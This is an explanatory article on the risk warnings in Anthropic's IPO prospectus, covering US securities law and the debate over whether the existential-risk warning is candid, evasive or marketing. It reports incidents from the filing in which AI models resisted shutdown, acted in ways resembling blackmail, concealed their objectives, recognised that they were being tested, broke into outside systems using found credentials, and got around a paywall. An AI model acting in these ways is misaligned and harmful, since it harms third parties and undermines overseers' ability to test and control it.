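# Anthropic's IPO Risk Warnings: Meaningful Disclosure or "Doom Marketing"?

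## The share offering and what its warnings say

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. US law required it to first tell buyers what might go wrong with their investment. One of its warnings was that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Companies about to sell shares usually warn about competitors, regulators and the economy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes, and people have argued about the warning ever since.

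Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and still run the company as chief executive and president. Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company. It is legally a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported revenue of almost $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

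### How a share offering works

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States, the company begins by filing a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, a document for buyers that describes the company's business, its accounts, its managers and their pay, and who will control it after the sale. One section contains the risk factors, each describing something that could make the investment lose value.

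SEC staff read the filing and may send comments, which the company answers with amendments. When the review is over, the SEC declares the registration "effective". Until then nobody may sell the shares or accept an offer to buy them, as Anthropic (2026) noted on the day it filed. The staff check whether the company has made the required disclosures. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment or vouch for the text. The cover of the S-1 carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that anyone who claims otherwise commits a crime. The warnings about AI are therefore Anthropic's own statements, which the SEC has not endorsed.

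### From the draft to the first day of trading

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, which lets the staff start reviewing the document before it is public. Four days earlier, it had raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. The announcement did not include a price or number of shares. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* quoted the company describing the step as an "option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review.

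The draft stayed private until 28 September, when Reuters reported on a copy it had seen, so the existential warning was widely known a month before the public could check its wording. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) appeared the next morning in Singapore. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) followed, also based on the draft.

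Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October, still without a price, and filed a first amendment a week later. Rijo explains that companies normally use a first amendment to answer comments from SEC staff or to update their accounts. This one brought the accounts up to the end of September, but Anthropic also added to the risk factors. It wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning AI that greatly speeds up the development of further AI.

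Anthropic's *S-1/A-2* (2026), the second amendment, filed on 10 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, reported that Nasdaq had approved the listing. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, five dollars above the top of the range, and raised the number of shares to 980 million.

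Trading began on 19 November under the symbol ANT, and the sale closed a day later. The banks handling it used their option to buy a further 147 million shares, and the offering raised about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Nearly all of that went to the company; existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares privately at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion.

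Anthropic produced a draft, a public S-1, three amendments and a final prospectus, and the wording of the risk factors changed between versions. The quotations below come from the S-1 of 26 October unless another version is named.

### The sentence about existential risk

Most news reports quoted six words of the sentence, but ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces all 61. Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concern is that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose catastrophic or existential risks "if not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". Anthropic ends with the circumstances it regards as most dangerous, which are when systems are "misused, replicated,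 weaponized" and when people allow them to run "with a high degree of autonomy".

Taken literally, the sentence reports that some people, including some of Anthropic's own staff, are concerned that AI might destroy humanity. Anthropic does not make that claim itself here. The sentence also refers to any sufficiently advanced system, whoever builds it, and does not mention Claude. Journalists tended to leave out both points. Nolan (2026), for instance, wrote in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic was warning about the technology it sells. That is an inference, though a fair one, since the company builds some of the most advanced systems in existence.

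The condition about safeguards is harder to interpret. An investor could take it as reassurance that appropriate safeguards will prevent a catastrophe. Elsewhere in the filing, however, Anthropic describes the safeguards on its own models as "incomplete", says they "may be outdated in light of evolving threat models", and concedes that people have got around them before and may do so again. Given that admission, the condition is not very reassuring, but the warning sentence does not include the admission, so readers have to connect the two passages themselves. Much of the later dispute comes from how the sentence is constructed, because its six famous words support those who find the warning alarmist, while those who find it evasive can cite the other 55.

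### The more specific warnings

Elsewhere Anthropic states a risk directly instead of reporting other people's concerns. It says "there is a risk" that AI systems acting with little supervision could take "harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It gives several possible causes: a system's aims might not match what people intend, which researchers call misalignment; its designers might have specified its objective wrongly; or it might act to preserve itself. Anthropic also counts a serious incident involving another developer's model among the threats to its business, as Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

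Anthropic says its "most capable models have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and it expects future models to show them as well. It does not say there that anyone has built such a weapon with Claude's help. It does describe actual harm from cyberattacks, in which attackers have used AI to find vulnerabilities, write malware and avoid detection. It adds that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm". Nolan also found a passage in which Anthropic warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries.

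Other warnings concern models that work against the people in charge of them. According to Mills's summary of the filing, AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. They have also become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Anthropic says its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result".

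According to The Straits Times, Anthropic also told investors in the September draft that it struggles to assess how safe a model is, partly because models can be aware of monitoring. In a safety test, researchers put a model in a staged situation where it could cheat or do damage, and watch what it does. If the model can tell that the situation is staged, its good behavior, even over many tests, is weak evidence of how it will act when nobody is testing it.

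Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one case a model found a password, used it to obtain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. If so, the incidents show weak containment and reckless pursuit of a task, but they are poor evidence for the warning about concealment.

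Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. It also warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the accompanying safety measures. Mills saw a tension here that stock-market investors could increase, since they will want Anthropic's models to be better than its competitors' models.

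Anthropic's reliance on its own product makes the problem worse. Claude models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out the company's research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model inside Anthropic could therefore damage the research that is supposed to detect misalignment, or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the work that models do unattended. The sentence Anthropic added on 2 November makes this warning more pressing because it says that AI's acceleration of its progress may be imminent.

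### How the warnings fit into the prospectus

Almost every one of these passages ends with the harm to Anthropic itself. Anthropic writes that if safety measures fall behind, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", and its business could suffer. It treats even the scale of a catastrophe as an insurance problem, warning that perhaps "no single insurer", and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm. This is largely because a risk factor is a statement about an investment, so a weapon or a rogue system has to appear as something that would cost shareholders money. Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at the Fletcher School at Tufts University, pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic lists even its own candour as a hazard, because its public statements about AI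 risk "may be used against us in litigation".

The same document is also meant to sell shares. Near the front, Anthropic calls AI one of "the most consequential technologies in human history" and writes that, if people manage it well, it could speed up science, raise economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders connect these benefits to the risks, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Readers who suspect that the warnings are part of the sales pitch can start from the fact that the promise and the threat both rest on the claim that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.

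Published figures for the length of the risk section vary. ABC News put it at about 90 pages of roughly 300, Nolan at about 94, and Ortutay at 93 of 335. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also gives 93. TechSpot's figure of 80 pages comes from the September draft. The section begins on page 26 of the October S-1, so 93 pages would take it to about page 118. That is 28% of the document's pages, and the share by word count is similar, at 69,800 of some 240,000.

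Other companies' risk sections were shorter. Axios, the news outlet Mills writes for, counted 50,400 words of risk factors in the IPO filing of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 in the filing of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Anthropic's section is about four and a half times as long as Meta's. The section from SpaceX, the rocket company that competes with Anthropic in AI, took up 38 pages of a filing of more than 250, or at most about 15%.

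These totals are a poor measure of how much Anthropic wrote about catastrophe, because they cover every risk factor in the filing. Those include the loss of key staff, a court fight with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude, and hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts for computing power that the company may have to pay for regardless of customer demand. They also include a governance structure that leaves most of the control with the co-founders and a body of trustees. Quantinuum's 50,400 words show that a young technology company can fill many pages with ordinary hazards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, found much repetition and boilerplate, and only brief mentions of existential risk.

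### The questions in dispute

People disagree about whether investors can learn from the warning how serious the danger is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has played the danger down to sound like a normal company. Others ask whether the warning obliges Anthropic to do anything differently. A third complaint is that the warning is advertising, because it suggests that a product that might threaten humanity must also be remarkably capable. Another question is who should judge the risk, since the prospectus is written for prospective investors but the harm it describes would fall on everyone else as well.

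## What the law requires of a risk warning

Every company that registers shares for sale to the US public has to publish risk factors, whatever it thinks of its prospects. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's rules on what company filings must contain, requires the company to discuss the "material factors" that make its shares a speculative or risky investment, give each risk its own heading, and explain concisely how that risk affects the company or the shares. That last requirement is why Anthropic described the results of a failure in AI safety as regulatory trouble and a damaged reputation.

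Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, said in CBS News's report on the filing that companies going public often disclose sprawling lists of risks. If a company's list runs past 15 pages, it must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front. Anthropic's list is about six times the 15-page threshold.

The SEC has tried to stop companies from padding their lists of risk factors. Item 105 discourages risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them anyway has to put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". Human extinction would put every company out of business, so in one sense it is as generic as a risk can be. But Anthropic, unlike most companies, builds the kind of system that might cause it, and the sentence about existential risk leaves that out. The passages on what Anthropic's own models have already done are much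 closer to what Item 105 requires.

### When a risk is material

The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a document sent to shareholders voting on the sale of their company. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Put another way, the missing fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The lower court had treated a fact as material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. The justices rejected that looser test because companies afraid of being sued would then bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Mowshowitz's complaints about repetition and boilerplate in the S-1 suggest that companies still disclose too much trivial information under the stricter test.

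*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the definition to securities fraud. Basic Inc. had falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. Basic could not have known that the talks would succeed, and the Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability weighed together with its magnitude.

An unlikely event can pass this test if the potential loss is large enough. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each as long as nothing goes wrong. There is a 40% chance that it will lose a lawsuit costing $2 a share, and a 1% chance that one of its products will cause a disaster that makes the shares worthless. The expected loss is 0.40 × $2, or 80 cents a share, from the lawsuit and 0.01 × $100, or $1 a share, from the disaster. The disaster is forty times less likely than the lawsuit but matters more to the investor.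 If its probability were 0.1%, the expected loss would be 10 cents a share, and lawyers could reasonably argue about whether to mention it. Judges reason in the same way, though they do not do this arithmetic and *Basic* set no threshold.

The calculation also shows that the test is poorly suited to existential risk. Nobody can lose more than $100 on a $100 share, so a 1% chance of human extinction counts as much as a 1% chance of ordinary bankruptcy. Extinction may even count for less, because it would also kill anyone who bought government bonds instead, so the risk gives investors no financial reason to prefer bonds. The disasters that affect the decision are those that ruin Anthropic but leave investors alive, such as a serious accident followed by lawsuits, a government ban or an exodus of customers. A lawyer could therefore argue that these smaller disasters are the material risk, and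 that the six famous words matter to investors mainly as a sign that such disasters are possible.

### Who can sue, and for what

Item 105 matters to companies largely because of Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which allows buyers to sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the SEC's rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November, so a court would examine the text as it stood that day, including the amendments.

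Buyers can sue under Section 11 without proving that anyone intended to deceive them, and most don't have to show that they relied on the prospectus. But they must show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This is easiest soon after an IPO and gets harder once employees and early investors sell unregistered shares into the same market. The technology companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately cannot sue under Section 11 over those shares.

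A buyer can sue the company, the executives who signed the registration statement, all the directors and the underwriters, which are the banks that sell the shares. Rijo counted 22 underwriters on the cover of the first amendment. Accountants and other experts can also be liable, but only for the parts they certified. If the buyer proves a material error or omission, the company has almost no defence, even if the mistake was innocent. The other defendants can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the text.

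A buyer who wins the suit recovers the price paid, up to the offering price, minus what the share was worth at the time of the suit or what the buyer sold it for. Defendants can subtract any part of the fall in price that had another cause. If Anthropic had left out a material risk and its shares had fallen from $83 to $50 when the omission came to light, the loss would be $33 a share. Anthropic reported that it and its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares, so the claims could reach about $37 billion.

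Buyers can also sue for fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, but they must prove that the defendant intended to deceive or was reckless. The Supreme Court narrowed these claims in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), which held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, because the missing fact must make something the company said misleading. The Court contrasted this with Section 11, under which a company can be liable simply for leaving out required information.

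### What protects a company's predictions

Companies that already report to the SEC have extra protection when they make predictions. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings. Congress excluded IPOs from this protection, known as the safe harbour. The usual justification is that a company new to the market has no public record of forecasts for investors to check, and its managers know far more about the business than any buyer. Anthropic therefore cannot use the safe harbour for the prospectus it used to sell these shares, though it can for many of its later reports.

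Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an older rule developed by judges that still applies, a court reads a prediction together with the warnings around it and may decide that the whole would not have misled a reasonable investor. The best-known example is a 1993 appeals court decision about bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to repay its debts, but also warned that the casino had no operating history and might not earn enough. When the casino ran into trouble, the bondholders sued. The court dismissed the case because the warnings were substantial and dealt specifically with the prediction.

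Anthropic's risk warnings give it legal cover for the optimistic parts of its prospectus, including those unrelated to AI safety. For example, in a passage reproduced by ABC News, the company writes that it believes AI will transform every sector of the economy, with a greater effect than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet. If that proves wrong and the shares collapse, the company's lawyers will point to the risk factors.

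The doctrine does not protect a company that warns only vaguely that all investments are risky, and no warning excuses a false statement about the present or the past. For example, a company that knows its product has failed a test cannot protect itself by writing that the product might fail one.

### Why lawyers add warnings

A company that leaves out a material risk can face a claim worth billions, but one that overstates a risk rarely faces any claim. Buyers usually lose nothing from an exaggerated warning, because the warning would have lowered the price if it had any effect. If the danger never appears, the shares should hold their value or rise, and Section 11 compensates only for losses.

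An exaggerated warning could hurt the people it scares away, but the Supreme Court has blocked their main way to sue. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), an antitrust settlement had required a company to offer shares to its former customers on favourable terms. One of them claimed that the company had made its prospectus deliberately gloomy so that customers would decline and it could sell the shares to others for more. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that only someone who bought or sold shares can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5, and this customer had not bought any.

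If leaving a warning out of a prospectus raises the chance of losing a $37 billion case by 0.1 percentage points, the omission has an expected cost of $37 million. Adding the warning costs almost nothing. Several sets of lawyers may make this calculation, since the directors and banks have their own liability. The cover of the original Anthropic filing lists 14 people to receive copies, at two outside law firms and at the company, and few people in such a group have much reason to argue for deleting a warning.

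This makes a warning weak evidence of what the company believes. Suppose a company that sincerely fears a catastrophe would include the warning 99% of the time, and one that privately thinks the idea absurd would include it 90% of the time on legal advice. A reader who considered the two equally likely before seeing the warning should afterwards put the probability that the company is sincere at only about 52%.

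But the 90% is probably too high for a warning about human extinction. All companies selling shares face the same incentives, yet Mills considers Anthropic the first in modern times to go to such extremes. Its history of public statements may explain part of the difference. In September, according to Ortutay, Dario Amodei warned that AI might be only six to twelve months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to take over the whole internet. If Anthropic had then sent investors a prospectus that did not mention catastrophe, a future plaintiff could have quoted its chief executive to show that the company knew about the risk and left it out. A company whose leaders had never said such things would be under less pressure to include the warning. If this explanation is right, the warning reflects Anthropic's stated views but is little further evidence that it sincerely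 holds them.

The wording of the existential sentence is cautious as well. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it omitted facts about the opinion's basis and the omission made the statement misleading. In the existential sentence, Anthropic reports other people's concerns without giving its own opinion, and the report is true whether or not those concerns are justified. This would make the sentence hard to challenge in court, but it also means investors learn little from it about the probability they would need for the test in *Basic*.

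### Risks that have already happened

The incentive to add warnings does not ensure that they are honest. A company can satisfy the letter of Item 105 by saying that something "could" happen when it already has. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has been strict about such wording. It covers San Francisco, where Anthropic is based.

The case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, concerned a software flaw in the social network Google+ that had exposed the private data of up to about 500,000 users to outside developers. Google found and fixed the flaw in March 2018. According to the shareholders' complaint, an internal memo warned that disclosing it would draw regulators' attention. Alphabet's next two quarterly reports said that its risk factors had not materially changed, and those risk factors described privacy failures only as something that could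 happen. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed the shareholders' fraud case to go ahead. The judges reasoned that the flaw could still matter to investors after it was fixed, because Google's business depends on users' trust. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The case against Facebook, now Meta, went further. Facebook warned investors that improper access to users' data could harm its business when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained and misused many users' data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, and that no such harm had yet occurred. In 2023 two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that the shareholders still had a plausible case, because a reader would have thought the misuse was hypothetical. The third judge accepted much of Facebook's argument.

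The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal and heard arguments in November 2024. Later that month it dismissed the appeal as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place without endorsing it, so other courts can still take a different view. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors concern the future and that a reasonable investor would not infer from them that nothing had gone wrong so far. This reasoning has some merit, because a company that had to list every past mishap next to every warning would add to the avalanche of information that worried the Court in *TSC*. But a company that warns something could happen when it knows it already has misleads readers about something that may matter.

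Anthropic's lawyers seem to have drafted with these cases in mind. In each of the following examples, the company reports what has already happened and then warns that it may happen again. In the passages that ABC News quotes, safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and the most capable models "have demonstrated, and future models are expected to demonstrate" dangerous abilities. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes the same approach to a pause in training. Anthropic reported that it had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier base model by more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft, and warned that similar pauses could postpone revenue.

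### The November amendment

Anthropic filed its second amendment on 10 November, eight days before the registration took effect. According to press reports, the company moved model misbehaviour to the top of the risk factors and added descriptions of actual incidents. These changes would fit the Ninth Circuit's rule, but the reports could give the impression that Anthropic had previously presented the risk as hypothetical.

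The October S-1 already described the best-known incidents, in which four models reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Almazora reported on them two weeks before the November amendment. An error during testing with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic said that it had notified everyone affected, suspended some of its cybersecurity tests on unreleased models, and paused some of its riskier training environments. The amendment may have given the four break-ins more prominence or added other incidents.

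Item 105 requires companies to organise their risk factors logically but not to rank them by importance. Courts, however, sometimes find a disclosure inadequate because the company scattered or buried the important facts. In a section of more than 90 pages, a general warning that models might misbehave could look hypothetical to someone who never reached the account of the break-ins. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was the first version to include a price range, which a company needs in the preliminary prospectus it circulates to prospective buyers. The risk factors were therefore in their new order when investors began to decide how many shares to request.

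It is unclear whether the change came from SEC staff, the underwriters' lawyers or Anthropic itself. The staff normally wait at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing their comments and the company's replies, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. If the letters show that the staff requested the change, readers could infer little from it about Anthropic's candour. If Anthropic made the change unprompted, that would be some evidence of candour, though the wish to avoid a lawsuit would be enough to explain it.

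New incidents can also create disclosure duties while a registration is pending. According to Almazora, Anthropic disclosed the day before the public filing that Claude had got around a paywall and collected publicly available voter totals for the state of Georgia without a person's authorisation. An incident like this may be too minor to be material on its own. Anthropic would have had to add a more serious one to the prospectus if it happened before 18 November, because Section 11 applies to the text as of that date.

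### Can a warning stop shareholders from suing?

Some critics see the warnings as a way to avoid blame. Wang Jiaqi, a commentator for China's *National Business Daily*, made this charge on 13 October, when only press accounts of the September draft were available. In *“末日IPO”估值2万亿美元，Anthropic把人类风险卖给了华尔街* ("'Doomsday IPO' valued at $2 trillion: Anthropic sells humanity's risk to Wall Street"), Wang (2026) called the disclosure calculated rather than candid. Wang argued that if Anthropic put the danger in writing now, shareholders could not sue it later, regulators could not blame it, and its founders and early investors could cash out in the meantime.

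Wang is right about one large group of claims. A shareholder who loses money in an AI disaster will struggle to argue that Anthropic concealed the possibility of one. Section 11 also bars recovery if the defendants prove that the buyer already knew the truth. The warnings weaken claims over optimistic forecasts under the bespeaks caution doctrine, and they make fraud harder to prove. But the law is designed to make companies disclose their material risks and to make investors who buy anyway bear them. Anthropic could not lawfully have omitted a risk it considered material, so benefiting from the warning does not show that it wrote the warning for that purpose.

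Shareholders can still sue over false statements of fact. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models in the test incidents tried to evade human oversight. If its internal records contained such evidence, the warnings about future misbehaviour would not excuse the statement. The warnings also would not excuse leaving out any serious incident that Anthropic knew about.

The warnings might help shareholders who sue the directors on the company's behalf. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's courts can hold directors liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risks or knowingly ignore signs of trouble. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court allowed such a case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board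 allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who had approved a prospectus that warned about dangerous AI would struggle to claim that they didn't know about the danger. But these cases are hard to win, and the warnings alone would not show that the board had failed to act.

Warning investors about a risk does not mean that other people have agreed to it or given up their right to sue if an AI system injures them. Almazora reported that the S-1 lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure-to-warn claims among the company's legal risks. Anthropic also says that the law has not settled whether AI systems are products or services, which could affect how much it has to pay. In a negligence case, plaintiffs could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic foresaw the type of harm.

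The weakest part of the charge is the claim that regulators could no longer blame the company. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic a compulsory demand for information on subjects including privacy and product safety. Warning investors about a hazard does not protect a company from such an inquiry. The SEC cannot reject an offering as a bad investment, but it can also bring its own case over a misleading prospectus.

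Existing shareholders sold about 2% of the shares in the offering, according to figures Anthropic published when it set the price. They may sell many more later, and Wang's complaint that the founders would keep the gains while humanity shared the losses does not depend on how many shares they sold in November.

If a catastrophe is some years away, the time limit on Section 11 claims may protect Anthropic better than its warnings do. Nobody can bring a claim more than three years after the shares were offered to the public, even if the omission is discovered only later. For the shares sold in this offering, that period ends in November 2029.

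## Whether the prospectus says too little about the danger

Wang objected that Anthropic had put the danger in writing to protect itself, but other readers object that the prospectus barely mentions it. Mowshowitz made the fullest case for this on 28 October, two days after the S-1 became public. He concluded that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", and that it mostly treats misalignment as "prosaic", an engineering problem like any other. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. He thinks it downplays the danger "quite a lot" and also downplays its willingness to pay for safety.

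### Checking his reading against the filing

Mowshowitz is right that the famous sentence is brief, at 61 of the 69,800 words of risk factors, or less than 0.1%. He is also right about its passive wording, since Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised" but doesn't say in that sentence that it shares them.

But "only" goes too far. *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* (Lim, 2026) describes a further warning. If AI systems take over much of AI research and people can no longer evaluate them or keep them safe, Anthropic expects the probability of a catastrophic or existential outcome to rise, and it counts its own systems among the possible causes. Carpenter's blog post *Anthropic's IPO statement* (2026) quotes what appears to be the same passage, in which Anthropic writes that if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, "we may be unable to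 adequately assess or mitigate the resulting risks". This warning is more serious than the one in the headlines because Anthropic makes it in its own name.

The charge about alignment is mostly fair. In another passage that Carpenter quotes, Anthropic warns that "any systemic flaw, bias, or error" in today's models could pass into later ones, "compounding across successive versions". It says its ability to deploy advanced and useful models "could be adversely affected" as a result. Carpenter finds such understatement comical. "Flaw" and "error" also describe ordinary software defects, whereas safety researchers worry about a model that secretly pursues an aim nobody gave it.

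Anthropic does describe that possibility elsewhere, when it reports that its models have become better at concealing their objectives. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, also found an admission that no ordinary software company makes to investors. As Claude does more of the company's work, Anthropic may lose sight of some processes, which could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". So the prospectus often describes misalignment in alarming terms and uses prosaic language mainly for the consequences, largely because of Item 105.

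Mowshowitz's point about the price of safety is harder to check. Anthropic did disclose that it had delayed a training run by more than a month to improve security. 凤凰网's *一边准备上市，一边警告AI可能危及人类* (2026) ("Preparing to go public while warning that AI may endanger humanity"), a Chinese account of the September draft, adds that Anthropic described safety work as expensive, with an unclear return, and as competing for money with computing power and highly paid researchers. Investors can tell that safety is costly, but not how much profit Anthropic would give up for it.

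### What Anthropic's own people have said

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in early September and warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, responded that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. One caption in The Straits Times describes the outcome only as AI killing humans, which could mean far fewer deaths. According to Nolan, Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

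Anthropic writes in the prospectus only that advanced AI "could" pose a risk of extinction, which would be accurate whether the probability was 0.01% or 25%. If extinction made a share bought at $83 worthless, the expected loss would be less than one cent at 0.01%, $8.30 at 10% and $20.75 at 25%. A buyer should not mark down the shares by these amounts, since extinction would ruin every other investment too, but the range shows how little the word "could" helps anyone applying the test in *Basic*.

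The staff estimates do not strictly contradict the filing, because Anthropic acknowledges concerns "within our organization", and Hubinger and Amodei both work there. But a reader would not guess from that phrase that the chief executive is among those concerned, or that he puts the risk as high as one in four. In September, a commentator at The State of AI predicted that the lawyers would translate catastrophic risk into terms that securities law can handle. The commentator also thought that if Anthropic underplayed the danger and a serving alignment lead publicly contradicted the filing, the company might be more exposed than if it had given a blunt warning. Anthropic has largely avoided such a contradiction by reporting concerns without assessing them.

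Investors received a vaguer account of the danger than some of Anthropic's best-informed people had already given in public. This does not show which account is closer to the truth. A columnist in Fortune (2026) welcomed the attention Coxon drew to the subject but complained that he had offered too little evidence. Hubinger's and Amodei's figures are personal judgements, and both men may be too pessimistic.

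### What an investor would still need

The draft omits the amount Anthropic spends on safety research, according to 凤凰网. Apart from a probability, this is the most obvious missing number. But earlier in September, the company had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety work.

That figure is better than nothing, but it covers only one week, so it cannot show whether the share is rising or falling, and it leaves out salaries. It is a share of research computing only, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing, including what it uses to serve customers, would presumably be smaller. The figure also depends on what the company counts as safety work, since research that makes a model more obedient can also make it easier to sell.

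Some investors would rather have other numbers. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, said in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that he was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures with real financial consequences. An investor like Malek would want to know how often models break out of their test environments, how long staff take to notice, and whether such failures are becoming more frequent. Anthropic describes individual incidents in some detail, but investors can't calculate a rate from a few incidents.

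Chakravorti found more everyday gaps by comparing the S-1 with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing. It does not mention deskilling, in which people lose skills because they let AI do their work. Chakravorti cites a Polish doctor whose skills had eroded this way. Deskilling is far less serious than extinction, but it could matter to shareholders sooner, because Anthropic's revenue depends on customers continuing to find that its models make them more productive.

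### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

The best-documented case of understatement concerns a risk report that Anthropic published in August, before any investor saw the prospectus. The case involves the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. According to Zinner, Anthropic meets this threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The second condition also requires that AI, and not just extra staff or computing power, plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that further acceleration seem likely.

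In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take about six months and three days, compared with six months at a factor of 2.

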